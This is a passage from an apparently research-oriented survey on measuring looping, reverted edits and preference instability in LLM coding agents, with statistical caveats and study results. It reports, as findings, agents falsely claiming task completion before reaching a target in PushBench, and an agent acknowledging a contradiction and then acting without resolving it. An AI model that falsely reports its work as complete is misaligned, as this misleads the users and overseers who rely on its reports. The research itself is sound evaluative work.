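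The indifference point measures a bias, which can be stable. A player wastes turns if it always waits until the value of abandoning reaches 3 before it leaves, but its choices are consistent. A researcher looking for instability would have to check how much the player's choices vary at the same value, and whether it switches back and forth between goals while the offers stay the same. The result also depends on the assumptions behind the tree search, because a player that expects the crab offers to recover may have a good reason to wait.

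Outside games like this one, researchers rarely know the value of abandoning a goal. A low rate of abandonment isn't necessarily good, because an agent can have one when it is stuck or has fixed on a wrong reading of the task. Wang, Gooding and colleagues used a model to sort the failed runs of several web agents, and between 42% and 49% fell into a category called "stuck midway", in which the agent kept repeating an action or a short sequence of actions. These agents needed to drop what they were doing sooner. (The model agreed with human labels in 37 of 40 test cases.)

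### Stopping short of a target

In some tasks, the user decides in advance when the agent may stop. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PushBench, in which the agent must submit a fixed number of items, such as 100 files from a software project that match a description. A hidden checker counts the different valid items the agent submits. If the agent ends the run or asks the user for help before reaching the target, it has stopped prematurely. If it also claims to be done, this is a false completion.

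Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 items, but only three of nine that asked for 100. The individual items were no harder to find, so the agents struggled to keep going. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted items, searched pages and the number remaining did not change how many tasks they completed.

An agent can miss its target without giving up. In LangGraph, a simpler harness, GPT-5.4 completed 17% of 36 tasks, stopped prematurely in 58% and ran out of steps in the rest. GPT-4.1-mini never stopped prematurely, but it ran out of steps in 92% of tasks, mostly because it kept resubmitting items. A count of abandoned goals would make GPT-4.1-mini look more persistent than GPT-5.4, even though it completed only half as many tasks.

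GPT-5.4 probably stopped early largely because it had lost track of its progress, rather than because it no longer favoured finishing the job. When the harness prevented it from stopping, it completed 22% of the tasks, only slightly more than before, and most of its submissions were duplicates. A version with the same target and a record of its past actions, searches and submissions completed 72%, and premature stops fell to 28%. Cai and colleagues point out that this version differed in other ways too, so the record may not explain all of the improvement. The record also didn't help GPT-4.1-mini, which completed 6% of tasks with it and started to stop prematurely in more than half.

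### Replacing the subgoal at every step

If a subgoal can be dropped too early or too late, there may be a best length of time to keep it. Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, tested this in a hierarchical latent reasoning model, not a tool-using agent. The model solves grid puzzles by repeatedly updating a set of internal numbers, without writing out any reasoning. A slow part of the network issues a subgoal, a direction for a faster part to move those numbers in. Each subgoal lasts for a fixed number of steps.

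| Steps each subgoal lasted | Training loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 | 1.674 |
| 2 | 1.638 |
| 3 | 1.544 |

Replacing the subgoal at every step did worse than having no subgoal. When it was replaced every three to eight steps, the loss stayed between 1.544 and 1.590, so keeping a subgoal somewhat too long did much less harm than replacing it constantly. Chadha attributes this to the fast part needing several steps in the same direction to build anything up.

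The evidence that keeping a subgoal helps is stronger than the evidence that replacing it at every step is worse than having no subgoals. Chadha repeated the three-step setting with five random starting points and got an average loss of 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045. Even the worst of the five, at 1.662, beat the run that replaced the subgoal at every step. But the run with replacement at every step was only 0.034 worse than the run without subgoals, a difference that could be due to chance. All these losses were measured on the training puzzles, and on a separate set, three-step subgoals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

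It isn't clear how far this applies to an agent with a to-do list. Chadha's model gets a new direction on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened to justify one. A coding agent can rewrite its list after every test and still keep the same next item. When it changes that item, the test result may be the reason.

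## Do the counts predict failure when the task is held fixed?

Failed runs usually contain more repeated calls and reverted edits than successful runs. But most of the studies that found this compared runs on different tasks. Hard tasks cause more failures and also take more steps. Repeats of every kind are more likely in a longer run.

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and a hard task ten times:

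| Task | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| Hard | 2 | 60 | 8 | 50 |
| Both | 10 | 28 | 10 | 43 |

On each task, the failed runs are shorter than the successful ones. When the two tasks are combined, the failed runs are 15 steps longer, because most of the failures come from the hard task, where every run is long. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

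Any count that grows with length has the same problem. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of repeating a call at each step, whatever the task and outcome. A 20-step run has a 64% chance of containing at least one repeat, and a 50-step run has a 92% chance. If every run had the average length for its group, about 70% of the successful runs and 85% of the failed runs would contain a repeat. *DeLoop* also defines its loop rate as the share of runs with at least one loop, so a researcher using it here would conclude that looping is associated with failure, even though the agent repeats calls at the same rate per step in both groups.

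### Are failed runs longer?

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs by three coding agents on two sets of SWE-bench issues, Verified and Lite. Each thought, action and result counted as a separate step. Failed runs were longer on average in all six comparisons, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The largest gap was for OpenHands on Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs 99. The paper suggests that stopping runs early could save computing time, but its comparison doesn't separate the effect of run length from that of issue difficulty.

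Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. They could compare the runs in two ways because almost every agent had attempted all 500 issues.

Each of the 19 agents took longer on its failed runs than on its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when different agents were compared on the same issue, the successful runs were longer. Across the 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of those issues.

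The second comparison is also confounded, because the successful runs on any given issue come disproportionately from stronger agents, which may work more thoroughly. For instance, agents that spent more of their steps on testing tended to solve more issues. The result means that a count can appear to predict either failure or success depending on what the researcher holds fixed, but not that an agent improves its chances by taking longer.

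Runs of similar length can also differ greatly. On one Django issue, two agents in the same harness took 37 and 36 steps. The first, using Claude Sonnet 4, made one edit to the source code and solved the issue. The second, using GPT-4, edited the code many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also examined 12 issues that needed only a short fix but that no agent solved. The best agent found the right file each time. They attributed ten of the failures to poor judgement about where to change the software, such as treating a symptom instead of its cause, and only one to an agent abandoning a correct fix. The sample is small, but it suggests that agents can fail on a simple task without undoing good work.

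### Detectors fixed in advance

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (July 2026) tested specific patterns on 2,500 runs, covering every issue in SWE-bench Verified once in each of five settings. Three settings used the OpenCode harness, with GLM-5, GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6 as the model. The other two ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Codex. The paper's program, TraceProbe, used rules that were fixed before the main analysis, so they couldn't be adjusted afterwards to strengthen their link with failure. However, several of the thresholds were chosen using SWE-bench Verified itself.

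Three of the rules concern repeated or undone work:

- A *search loop* is at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no file write and no validation command, such as a test run, in between.
- *Re-read churn* is at least three reads of the same file within ten actions, with no write to that file in between.
- *Tool oscillation* is at least two cycles in which the agent reads a file, writes to it and reads it again, where the write either failed or was "reverted".

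TraceProbe labels a write as reverted whenever a later write to the same file overwrites it, even if the old text doesn't come back. An agent that reads a file, writes a draft, and then rereads and improves it twice would therefore count as oscillating.

The table shows the percentage of runs that contained each pattern. The difficulty levels come from human estimates of how long a fix would take: under 15 minutes for easy issues, up to an hour for medium ones and longer for hard ones.

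| Runs | Search loop | Re-read churn | Tool oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 41.1 | 34.0 | 5.0 |
| Failed | 56.1 | 44.7 | 8.8 |
| Easy issues | 34.2 | 25.5 | 3.4 |
| Medium issues | 49.5 | 43.0 | 6.7 |
| Hard issues | 67.6 | 51.6 | 13.8 |

All three patterns are more common in failed runs, but they also become much more common as the issues get harder. The study reports the number of resolved and failed runs at each difficulty level, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap difficulty explains. If resolved and failed runs at the same level contained search loops equally often, failed runs would still have the higher overall rate, 49.8% against 43.5%, because a larger share of them come from harder issues. That 6.3-percentage-point difference is about two fifths of the actual gap. By the same calculation, difficulty accounts for about half of the gap for re-read churn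 and for tool oscillation. Three levels are a coarse measure of difficulty, so a finer one might well account for more.

The researchers then applied the same rules to 1,330 runs on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Each ratio below is the odds of finding a pattern in resolved runs divided by the odds in failed runs, so a ratio below 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

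| Measure | Search loop | Re-read churn | Tool oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs, Verified | 45.2% | 37.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of runs, Pro | 65.0% | 30.3% | 4.8% |
| Ratio, Verified | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Ratio, Pro | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.34 |

Search loops were more common in failed runs on both benchmarks. Tool oscillation was more common in failed runs on SWE-bench Verified but more common in resolved runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Only about 64 runs on Pro contained it, so its association with success there could be due to chance, but the strong association with failure on Verified clearly didn't carry over to Pro. Perhaps harder issues more often take several drafts to fix well.

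These results weaken the case for using such patterns as evidence of thrashing. Tool oscillation, the only one of the three that involves undone work, was the least reliable. The search loop was the most reliable, but an agent can produce one by reading ten different files in a row.

The harness also affected the counts. With Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, re-read churn appeared in 43.6% of OpenCode runs and 16.9% of Claude Code runs, although the two harnesses resolved similar shares of the tasks. A developer who didn't know the harnesses differed might conclude that the figures came from two models, one much more forgetful than the other.

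TraceProbe can also align a failed run with a resolved run of the same issue from another setting. Depending on the settings, the failed run's choice of files differed from the resolved run's in 38.5% to 95.0% of comparisons, and its editing was less stable, with more rewrites or repeated failures, in 15.4% to 43.6%. In a related check, using a different successful run as the reference changed the rating for choice of files in 0.69% of comparisons and the rating for stable editing in 22.1%. Successful agents evidently differ a lot in how much they rewrite, so a normal amount is hard to define.

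### The same agent on the same task

Holding both the agent and the task fixed requires repeated attempts. For *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) collected datasets in which the same agent had tried the same tasks several times. They measured predictions with AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

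In one of their examples, an agent solves one Django issue in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A predictor ignores what happens in the runs and gives each run the failure rate of its issue, which is 0.1 or 0.9. There are 10 failed and 10 successful runs, so there are 100 possible pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failed run is from the harder issue and the successful run is from the easier one, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
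- In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same issue, so their scores tie.
- In one pair, the failed run is from the easier issue, so the predictor is wrong.

Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90 across both issues but only 0.50 within either issue, because it gives every attempt at the same issue the same score.

In general, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, then

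*A*(pooled) = *w* × *A*(within) + (1 − *w*) × *A*(cross).

Here *w* is 0.18, but with hundreds or thousands of tasks it is close to zero. More than 99.93% of the pairs in the study's datasets compared different tasks or different agents, so a pooled score can be high even if the predictor extracts no useful information from the run in progress.

This is what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found. In 80,036 runs by SWE-agent with three Llama models, a predictor that knew only how often the other attempts had failed had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Within tasks, a score based on the failure rate is 0.500 by definition. Another predictor used features of the run itself, including its length, errors and repetition. These are its scores:

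| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task score stayed at about 0.50 from the second turn to the twentieth. In a dataset with 17 models, the score was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. So trajectories contain some information about which attempts will fail, but it tends to appear late and mostly in weaker models.

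Run length did no better when the task was held fixed. On a fourth dataset, a predictor that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled score than one that used the model's internal activity. Within tasks, the length-only predictor scored between 0.502 and 0.503 over the first ten turns.

None of these predictors was designed to detect thrashing. Repetition was one of many features they used, and a count designed specifically to track reverted edits might do better. But it would have to do much better to justify stopping runs early. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed token budget, early stopping helped in their main dataset only once the within-task score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early predictors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. A monitor like Liu and colleagues' may not need to be as accurate, because it advises the agent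 and lets it continue.

Failures may be hard to predict partly because successful runs also go wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,794 runs of command-line tasks by seven models in three harnesses. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to a sign of error in 92% of successful runs, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. Counting every correction as wasted work would therefore penalise behaviour that is more common in successful runs.

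Zhao and colleagues also marked the point in each failed run after which the agent never recovered. After that point, 15% of the failed runs consisted mainly of repeating the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of all the wasted steps. This repetition came too late to have caused the failures, but a count over the whole run would include it and so make repetition look like a better warning of failure than it was.

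### Steady agents with wrong answers

An agent can also have a low count because it never questions a mistake. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times on each of 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, the astronomy library Astropy converts certain arrays to a different type when a user adds them to a table. The fix was to remove the four lines that do this. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future. Each run took 30 to 50 steps and ended with a patch that failed the tests. GPT-5 misread the issue in the same way, but took only seven steps.

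These agents stuck to one plan within each run and across runs. They were wrong about what the issue required, so a measure of wavering could not detect their mistake.

On 19 of the 50 issues, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, but no patch passed. Mehta's loop detector detects sequences of three commands that repeat at least three times. It flagged every issue on which Gemini 3.1 Pro never submitted a patch, including one where Gemini kept reading the same code until it reached the 250-step limit. It flagged nothing for GPT-5, so it missed those 19 issues.

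Mehta argues that such failures come from a fixed misreading, citing the similarity between wrong patches for the same issue. GPT-5's wrong patches had a similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated issues. But two patches for the same issue will usually have more in common anyway, and GPT-5's average similarity across all issues was 0.29. The Astropy runs are better evidence because Mehta traced the misreading itself in those runs.

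Shorter runs were also more likely to end in this kind of failure (*r* = −0.26), but that correlation is across runs from four models combined. GPT-5 and Llama 4 had by far the most of these failures and also took the fewest steps. Differences between the models could explain the correlation, just as differences between tasks can make failed runs look longer.

An earlier paper by Mehta, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), found that consistency can be a good or a bad sign depending on the task. Across 8,000 runs, agents were right 82% to 87% of the time on tasks where they used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. On hard tasks the pattern reversed. Behaviour was consistent in 61 combinations of a model and a hard task. The marking program scored 52 of these as wrong, and about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors.

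### How to report a count

Here are five invented runs by one agent on one task:

| Run | Outcome | Steps | Reverted edits | Reverted edits per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 100 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Failed | 80 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Solved | 40 | 2 | 5.0 |
| 4 | Solved | 50 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Solved | 60 | 2 | 3.3 |

There are six ways to pair a failed run with a solved one. The failed run has more reverted edits in four pairs and the same number in two, so the raw count has a within-task AUROC of 5/6 (0.83). But the failed run is longer in all six pairs, so length alone has an AUROC of 1.00. The failed run has more reverted edits per 100 steps in only three pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. In these runs, the raw count predicts failure only because the failed runs were longer.

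A researcher should report the counts as rates per step, compare runs of the same task by the same agent, and give the score that run length achieves alone. To combine tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task's score by its number of pairs.

A rate still needs to be reported with the total number of steps, because it can fall without any change in the amount of waste. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compares runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at lower and higher reasoning effort. At higher effort, the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4, mostly because the agent explored and read more. The number of actions after the last productive one barely changed, from 6.1 to 5.6, but their share of all actions fell from about 19% to 10%. Dividing by length can also hide some of the damage when thrashing itself makes a run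 longer.

Comparing runs within tasks also leaves out every task that the agent always solves or always fails. This would exclude GPT-5's 19 issues, which had no successful run to compare with the failures. The report should give the number of tasks with both outcomes and describe the others separately.

Repeated runs show how much a count varies by chance. Badertdinov and Golubev had five runs per task for many of their agents. They split four of the five into two halves and compared each agent with itself on six measures, one of which counted consecutive failures of the same command. At least one measure appeared to differ between the halves in 30.5% of the splits, and three or more differed in only 0.8%. A researcher who tries six counts and reports only the one that separates two agents will therefore often be reporting chance variation.

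*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a two-point improvement in an agent's success rate takes about nine runs per issue, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

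## How could a reversal be traced to unstable preferences?

To find out why an agent reversed its work, a researcher has to change one part of the situation and see whether the agent still reverses, because even a carefully reported count doesn't show the cause. This takes a harness that can save the environment state and the history at any step and restart the run from there. *DeLoop* tested one cause this way by deleting the record of a finished call, and the model then repeated the call far more often. The same approach can test the other explanations.

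### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an agent adds a line, removes it and adds it again after the harness has shortened its history. A researcher can restore the missing steps, restart the run just before the last edit and sample the agent's next action many times. If the agent now rarely adds the line, it had probably forgotten its earlier edits. If it still adds the line, it may be using the restored history poorly. Inserting a short reminder just before the choice would help check this.

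To test whether a reversal came from random choice, the researcher repeatedly samples the agent's next action from two saved points, one just before it made the edit and one just before it undid it. If the agent favours the edited file in 70% of samples at both points, its tendency has not changed and the reversal was due to chance. If the rates are 95% and 10%, something between the two points changed the choice. That may have been an observation, such as a failing test, which the researcher can check by replacing the failing result with a passing one and sampling again.

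Adding a penalty for undoing work shows how strongly an agent prefers one version to another. An indifferent agent should stop swapping versions as soon as there is any penalty, while an agent with a good reason to switch should accept a penalty up to the value of the change. In the earlier example with losses of 10 and 5, a failed test raised the probability of broken discounts to 0.6. Removing the line then lowers the expected loss from 6 to 5, so any penalty above 1 should stop the agent from removing it. An agent that knowingly accepts penalties to go from A to B to C and back to A, without learning anything on the way, is behaving as an agent with cyclic preferences would. However, the penalty has to matter to the agent, and an agent that has forgotten the earlier penalties will accept them again for that reason alone.

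A researcher can copy the run before and after the reversal, ask each copy which of two results it prefers, and then discard the copies so that the question doesn't affect the real run. It is better to state the facts in the question, for instance that one version crashes on empty baskets and the other miscalculates discounts, and ask which fault the agent would rather leave in. The answer to "Which file would you hand in?" also depends on what the agent believes, so an agent that has just seen a failed test has good reason to change its answer even if its preferences haven't changed.

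Each test suits several measures. The table pairs each measure with a rival cause that it often leaves open.

| Measure | Rival cause | Deciding test | Result that supports the rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | Forgotten information | Restore the record and sample again | The repeat becomes rare |
| Return to an earlier state | Random choice | Restart from both visits and sample many times | The mix of choices is the same |
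| Reverted edit | Relevant new information | Replace the observation and sample again | The reversal becomes rare |
| Repeated swapping between versions | Indifference | Charge for each undo | A small charge stops the swapping |
| Abandoned subgoal | Changed belief about its value | Ask for the preference between the same two results before and after, with the facts stated | The answer stays the same |

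### One reversal, tested

In the basket run, the agent removed its new line at step 3, after a test failed, and put it back at step 4. Suppose a researcher samples the agent's next action 100 times from just before each step. The agent keeps the line in 20 of the samples from before step 3 and puts it back in 90 of those from before step 4. The probability of choosing the edited file has risen from *p* = 0.2 to *q* = 0.9.

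The chance that one draw from each point gives different choices is *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*, or 0.74. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, split this quantity into two parts:

(*q* − *p*)² + [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]

The first part measures drift, which is a change in the agent's probabilities, and the part in brackets measures randomness. Here drift contributes 0.49 and randomness 0.25. For an agent that chooses the edited file with probability 0.7 at both points, drift is zero and randomness is 0.42. With 100 samples per point, chance could easily produce a gap of ten percentage points, but not one of 70.

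So the agent's tendency changed before step 4. The obvious reason is the printout, which showed that the discount code never uses the new line. To test this, the researcher replaces the printout with one that leaves out the discount code. If the agent now puts the line back in only 15 samples, the printout explains the reversal and the researcher can stop looking for a cause.

But suppose the agent still puts the line back in 88 samples, and neither a reminder of the failed test nor a moderate penalty for the extra edit makes a difference. Forgetting and indifference then look unlikely, so the researcher asks which fault the agent would rather leave in. If most copies from before step 3 would rather leave the crash, and most copies from before step 4 would rather leave the wrong discounts, the agent's preference has changed for no apparent reason. If most copies from both points would rather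 leave the crash, the agent is acting against a preference it states consistently, and a mistaken belief about what the line does would be a more likely cause than an unstable preference.

In either case, the agent might have found a reason in the new printout that the researcher missed.

### Agents that alternate in games

Lorè and colleagues used their formula to study how long agents keep to one policy in repeated games. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a game, each choosing A or B every round. The study covered four games, six ways of describing the situation and four small open-weight models. Without messages between the players, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each player could send a non-binding sentence before choosing, the rate fell to 18.9%.

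Random choice cannot explain the highest switching rates. An agent that picks A with a fixed probability *p*, independently each round, switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4% of the time, and it switched at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs.

This alternation lowered the players' scores. In a game called Harmony, a player earns 5 or 3 points for choosing A, depending on the partner's choice, and 1 or 0 for choosing B, so A is always better. Yet both players alternated in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. In about three quarters of those pairs, both players chose the same option each round, so they averaged 2.5 points a round instead of the 5 they would have earned by always choosing A. Copying the partner's last move would not produce this pattern.

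These agents would score as extreme thrashers on a count of returns, and they learned nothing in Harmony that could justify going back to B. But they probably did not want a different outcome every round. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply tend not to repeat the most recent action, and say that testing this would require changing how the prompt presents earlier rounds. Removing Qwen's own last move from the prompt would reverse the record test. If Qwen then stopped alternating, the cause would be a habit rather than a preference between outcomes.

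They also replayed recorded games and calculated the model's probabilities with and without the partner's latest message. For Qwen, the message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, of which 4.2 came from less drift and 8.7 from less randomness. In another experiment, removing one component of Qwen's internal activity raised switching in one game from 6% to 70%, while its individual choices remained close to certain. As with the loops in *TIDE*, an agent can switch repeatedly even when there is little randomness in each choice.

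### Are language models' preferences consistent?

Evidence is mixed on whether models express consistent preferences when researchers ask directly. Consistent answers would make unstable preferences a less plausible explanation for reversals.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare items in pairs. Two tasks, choosing the funnier joke and choosing which person a runaway car should hit, called for judgement. The other two, choosing the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life, had correct answers. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared every pair repeatedly.

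Chawla and colleagues' null model is a single ranking with noise. Each item has a fixed score, the model adds independent noise to both scores in a comparison, and the item with the higher total wins. Under this model, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A's win rate against C must be at least the larger of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points, even though the choices contain no cycle. They averaged these shortfalls over sets of three items and compared the result with simulated data from the null model.

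In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfalls were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain. Some choices formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. To rule out presentation biases, the researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and gave the items random labels. The violations remained when they analysed each wording and order separately.

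Chawla and colleagues propose that each model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them on each occasion. This proposal resembles the account of human choice by Regenwetter and colleagues. On several tasks, the proposal predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. By this method, DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of almost five rankings of whom to sacrifice, while Gemma 4 31B had one.

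The factual tasks make this harder to interpret as a finding about preferences. OLMo 3 7B also had the equivalent of almost five rankings of cities by population, and it presumably has no preference about which city is larger. The rankings may instead reflect different ways of estimating an answer. Multiple rankings also can't fully explain the violations of the null model, because Gemma 3 12B violated it on every task but needed only one ranking on three of the four. Chawla and colleagues note that such violations can also arise when items differ in more than one respect. For example, a model could violate the null model without changing its preferences if a slightly improved copy of a joke beat the original almost every time, while both beat an unrelated joke only 55% of the time.

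In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used dollar amounts, whereas the Chawla study used choices. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. In the first, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the second, they presented two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

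If the model's answers come from a single utility function, its answers to the two questions must be consistent. Suppose it says that the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $350 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $250 and $280. X then leaves the person $50 better off and Y $70, so the price of Y could rise by $20 before the person became indifferent. If the model instead answers that Y would have to become $10 cheaper, that answer implies that X is the better offer, while its earlier valuations imply that Y is.

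Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to reduce noise, then found the utility values that best fit all the averages. Large discrepancies remained in all three domains, particularly between the two forms of question. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the study is not direct evidence about an agent's own preferences when it edits a file. But it shows that researchers who ask for a preference before and after a reversal should use the same form of question both times.

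A model's preferences can also depend heavily on how a choice is framed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes asking models to choose between a change in their own treatment and being slightly helpful to a user. The researchers repeated each choice 30 times with different wordings and orders. Mythos Preview departed from its own majority answer 8% of the time, and every model in the comparison did so less than 24% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 chose the change in its treatment 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when it mentioned the company's model welfare team, and 90% when it added that models may undervalue their own welfare.

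Stated preferences may also predict actions poorly. Eleos AI Research, which assessed Mythos Preview for the same card, found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. It tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but did not pick them over concrete and simple ones.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports a similar gap. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict play in three games where private gain conflicts with the good of the group. However, a model fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others.

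The method estimates preferences and decision errors together. A utility function covers the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters allow for short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last action, occasional lapses and general imprecision. Without these parameters, a short-sighted agent might look selfish. A researcher could test the simple explanation for Qwen's alternation by adding a parameter for a tendency to avoid the last action. But the method treats preferences as fixed within a game, so a preference that changed halfway through would probably appear as imprecision or lapses.

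Most of these results come from choices researchers posed directly, and even the games are short and tightly structured. An agent that ranks jokes inconsistently may still prefer the same outcome throughout a 60-step repair whose goal a user has set.

### Objectives that change during one run

Neuroscientists have methods for following an individual's objectives over time, because an animal in a maze cannot explain why it turned round. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would make the behaviour sensible. The usual version assumes that the reward never changes. In 2022, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, allowed it to vary. As *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes their method, the reward at time *t* is a weighted sum of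 a few "goal maps":

*r*ₜ(*s*) = *w*₁(*t*)*g*₁(*s*) + *w*₂(*t*)*g*₂(*s*) + …

Each map *g* gives a value to every place *s*, and the weights *w* change smoothly. One map might reward reaching water and another entering unexplored corridors. The 2023 paper replaces the smooth weights with sudden switches between objectives, which would suit an agent that drops one plan for another.

A switch in the inferred reward may not reflect a change in preference. In one widely used dataset, ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours, and each could collect water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that leaves after drinking still wants water but has to wait for more. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) therefore lets decisions depend on what the animal has done before. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns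 from the data how much history matters, and it predicted the mice's moves better than the 2025 method did. It was also tested in a simulated grid with one intention to reach the goal and another to abandon it.

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that mice hunting crickets switched between a small set of objectives within a trial. The models also predicted actions that were not used to fit them.

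Such a method could easily mislead if applied to the basket run. A model given only the files would infer a reward for the edited file, then the original, then the edited file again. If its state description also included the failed test and the printout, one unchanging reward would be enough to explain the switches. A coding agent also rarely meets the same choice often enough in one run to fit a reward, whereas a mouse passes the same junctions repeatedly. Simple environments such as the mazes of Park and colleagues would be a better place to start.

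### Naming a problem and proceeding anyway

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a conflict that its edits do not. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) look for places where an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influence which others, knowing that nothing influences the variable U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed the arrows without investigating why they were wrong, and failed the task.

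An agent has resolved the conflict if it says it is unsure but picks the best available option, or if it tries a genuinely different approach. Admitting uncertainty is therefore not enough to count as an unresolved conflict.

Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search for the pattern in 44 runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Claude flagged 16 runs, of which 15 failed (94%), while 13 of the other 28 failed (46%). In 43 runs by Gemma4-31B, 75% of the flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could be due to chance. In 13 of the Gemma runs, the model wrote no separate reasoning for Claude to read. The comparison also does not hold the task fixed. Counting words such as "however" and "wait" separated failed Qwen runs from successful ones about as well as Claude did. Pandya and colleagues say their results show that the flags predict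 failure, but not that they correctly identify strained coherence.

In this pattern, what the agent writes conflicts with what it does next, which makes it different from a reversal. An agent with stable preferences could behave this way if it cares more about satisfying a checker than about finding the right answer, or if it sees the problem but doesn't know how to fix it. Flagged steps may be good places to restart a run and sample, although the first flag typically came about 84% of the way through a failed run.

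### Variation between separate runs

"Incoherence" can also refer to differences between runs, which are easy to confuse with reversals inside one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually collect at least 30 attempts at each task and divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results differ from the average. The error-incoherence measure is variance divided by total error.

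For coding tasks, error-incoherence depends on which of an issue's tests each run passes. If an issue has one test and the agent passes it in a share *q* of runs, the error is 1 − *q*, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it equals *q*, the pass rate. With two tests, agents with the same average score can have different error-incoherence. An agent that always passes one test and always fails the other has an error-incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each test half the time has one of 0.5.

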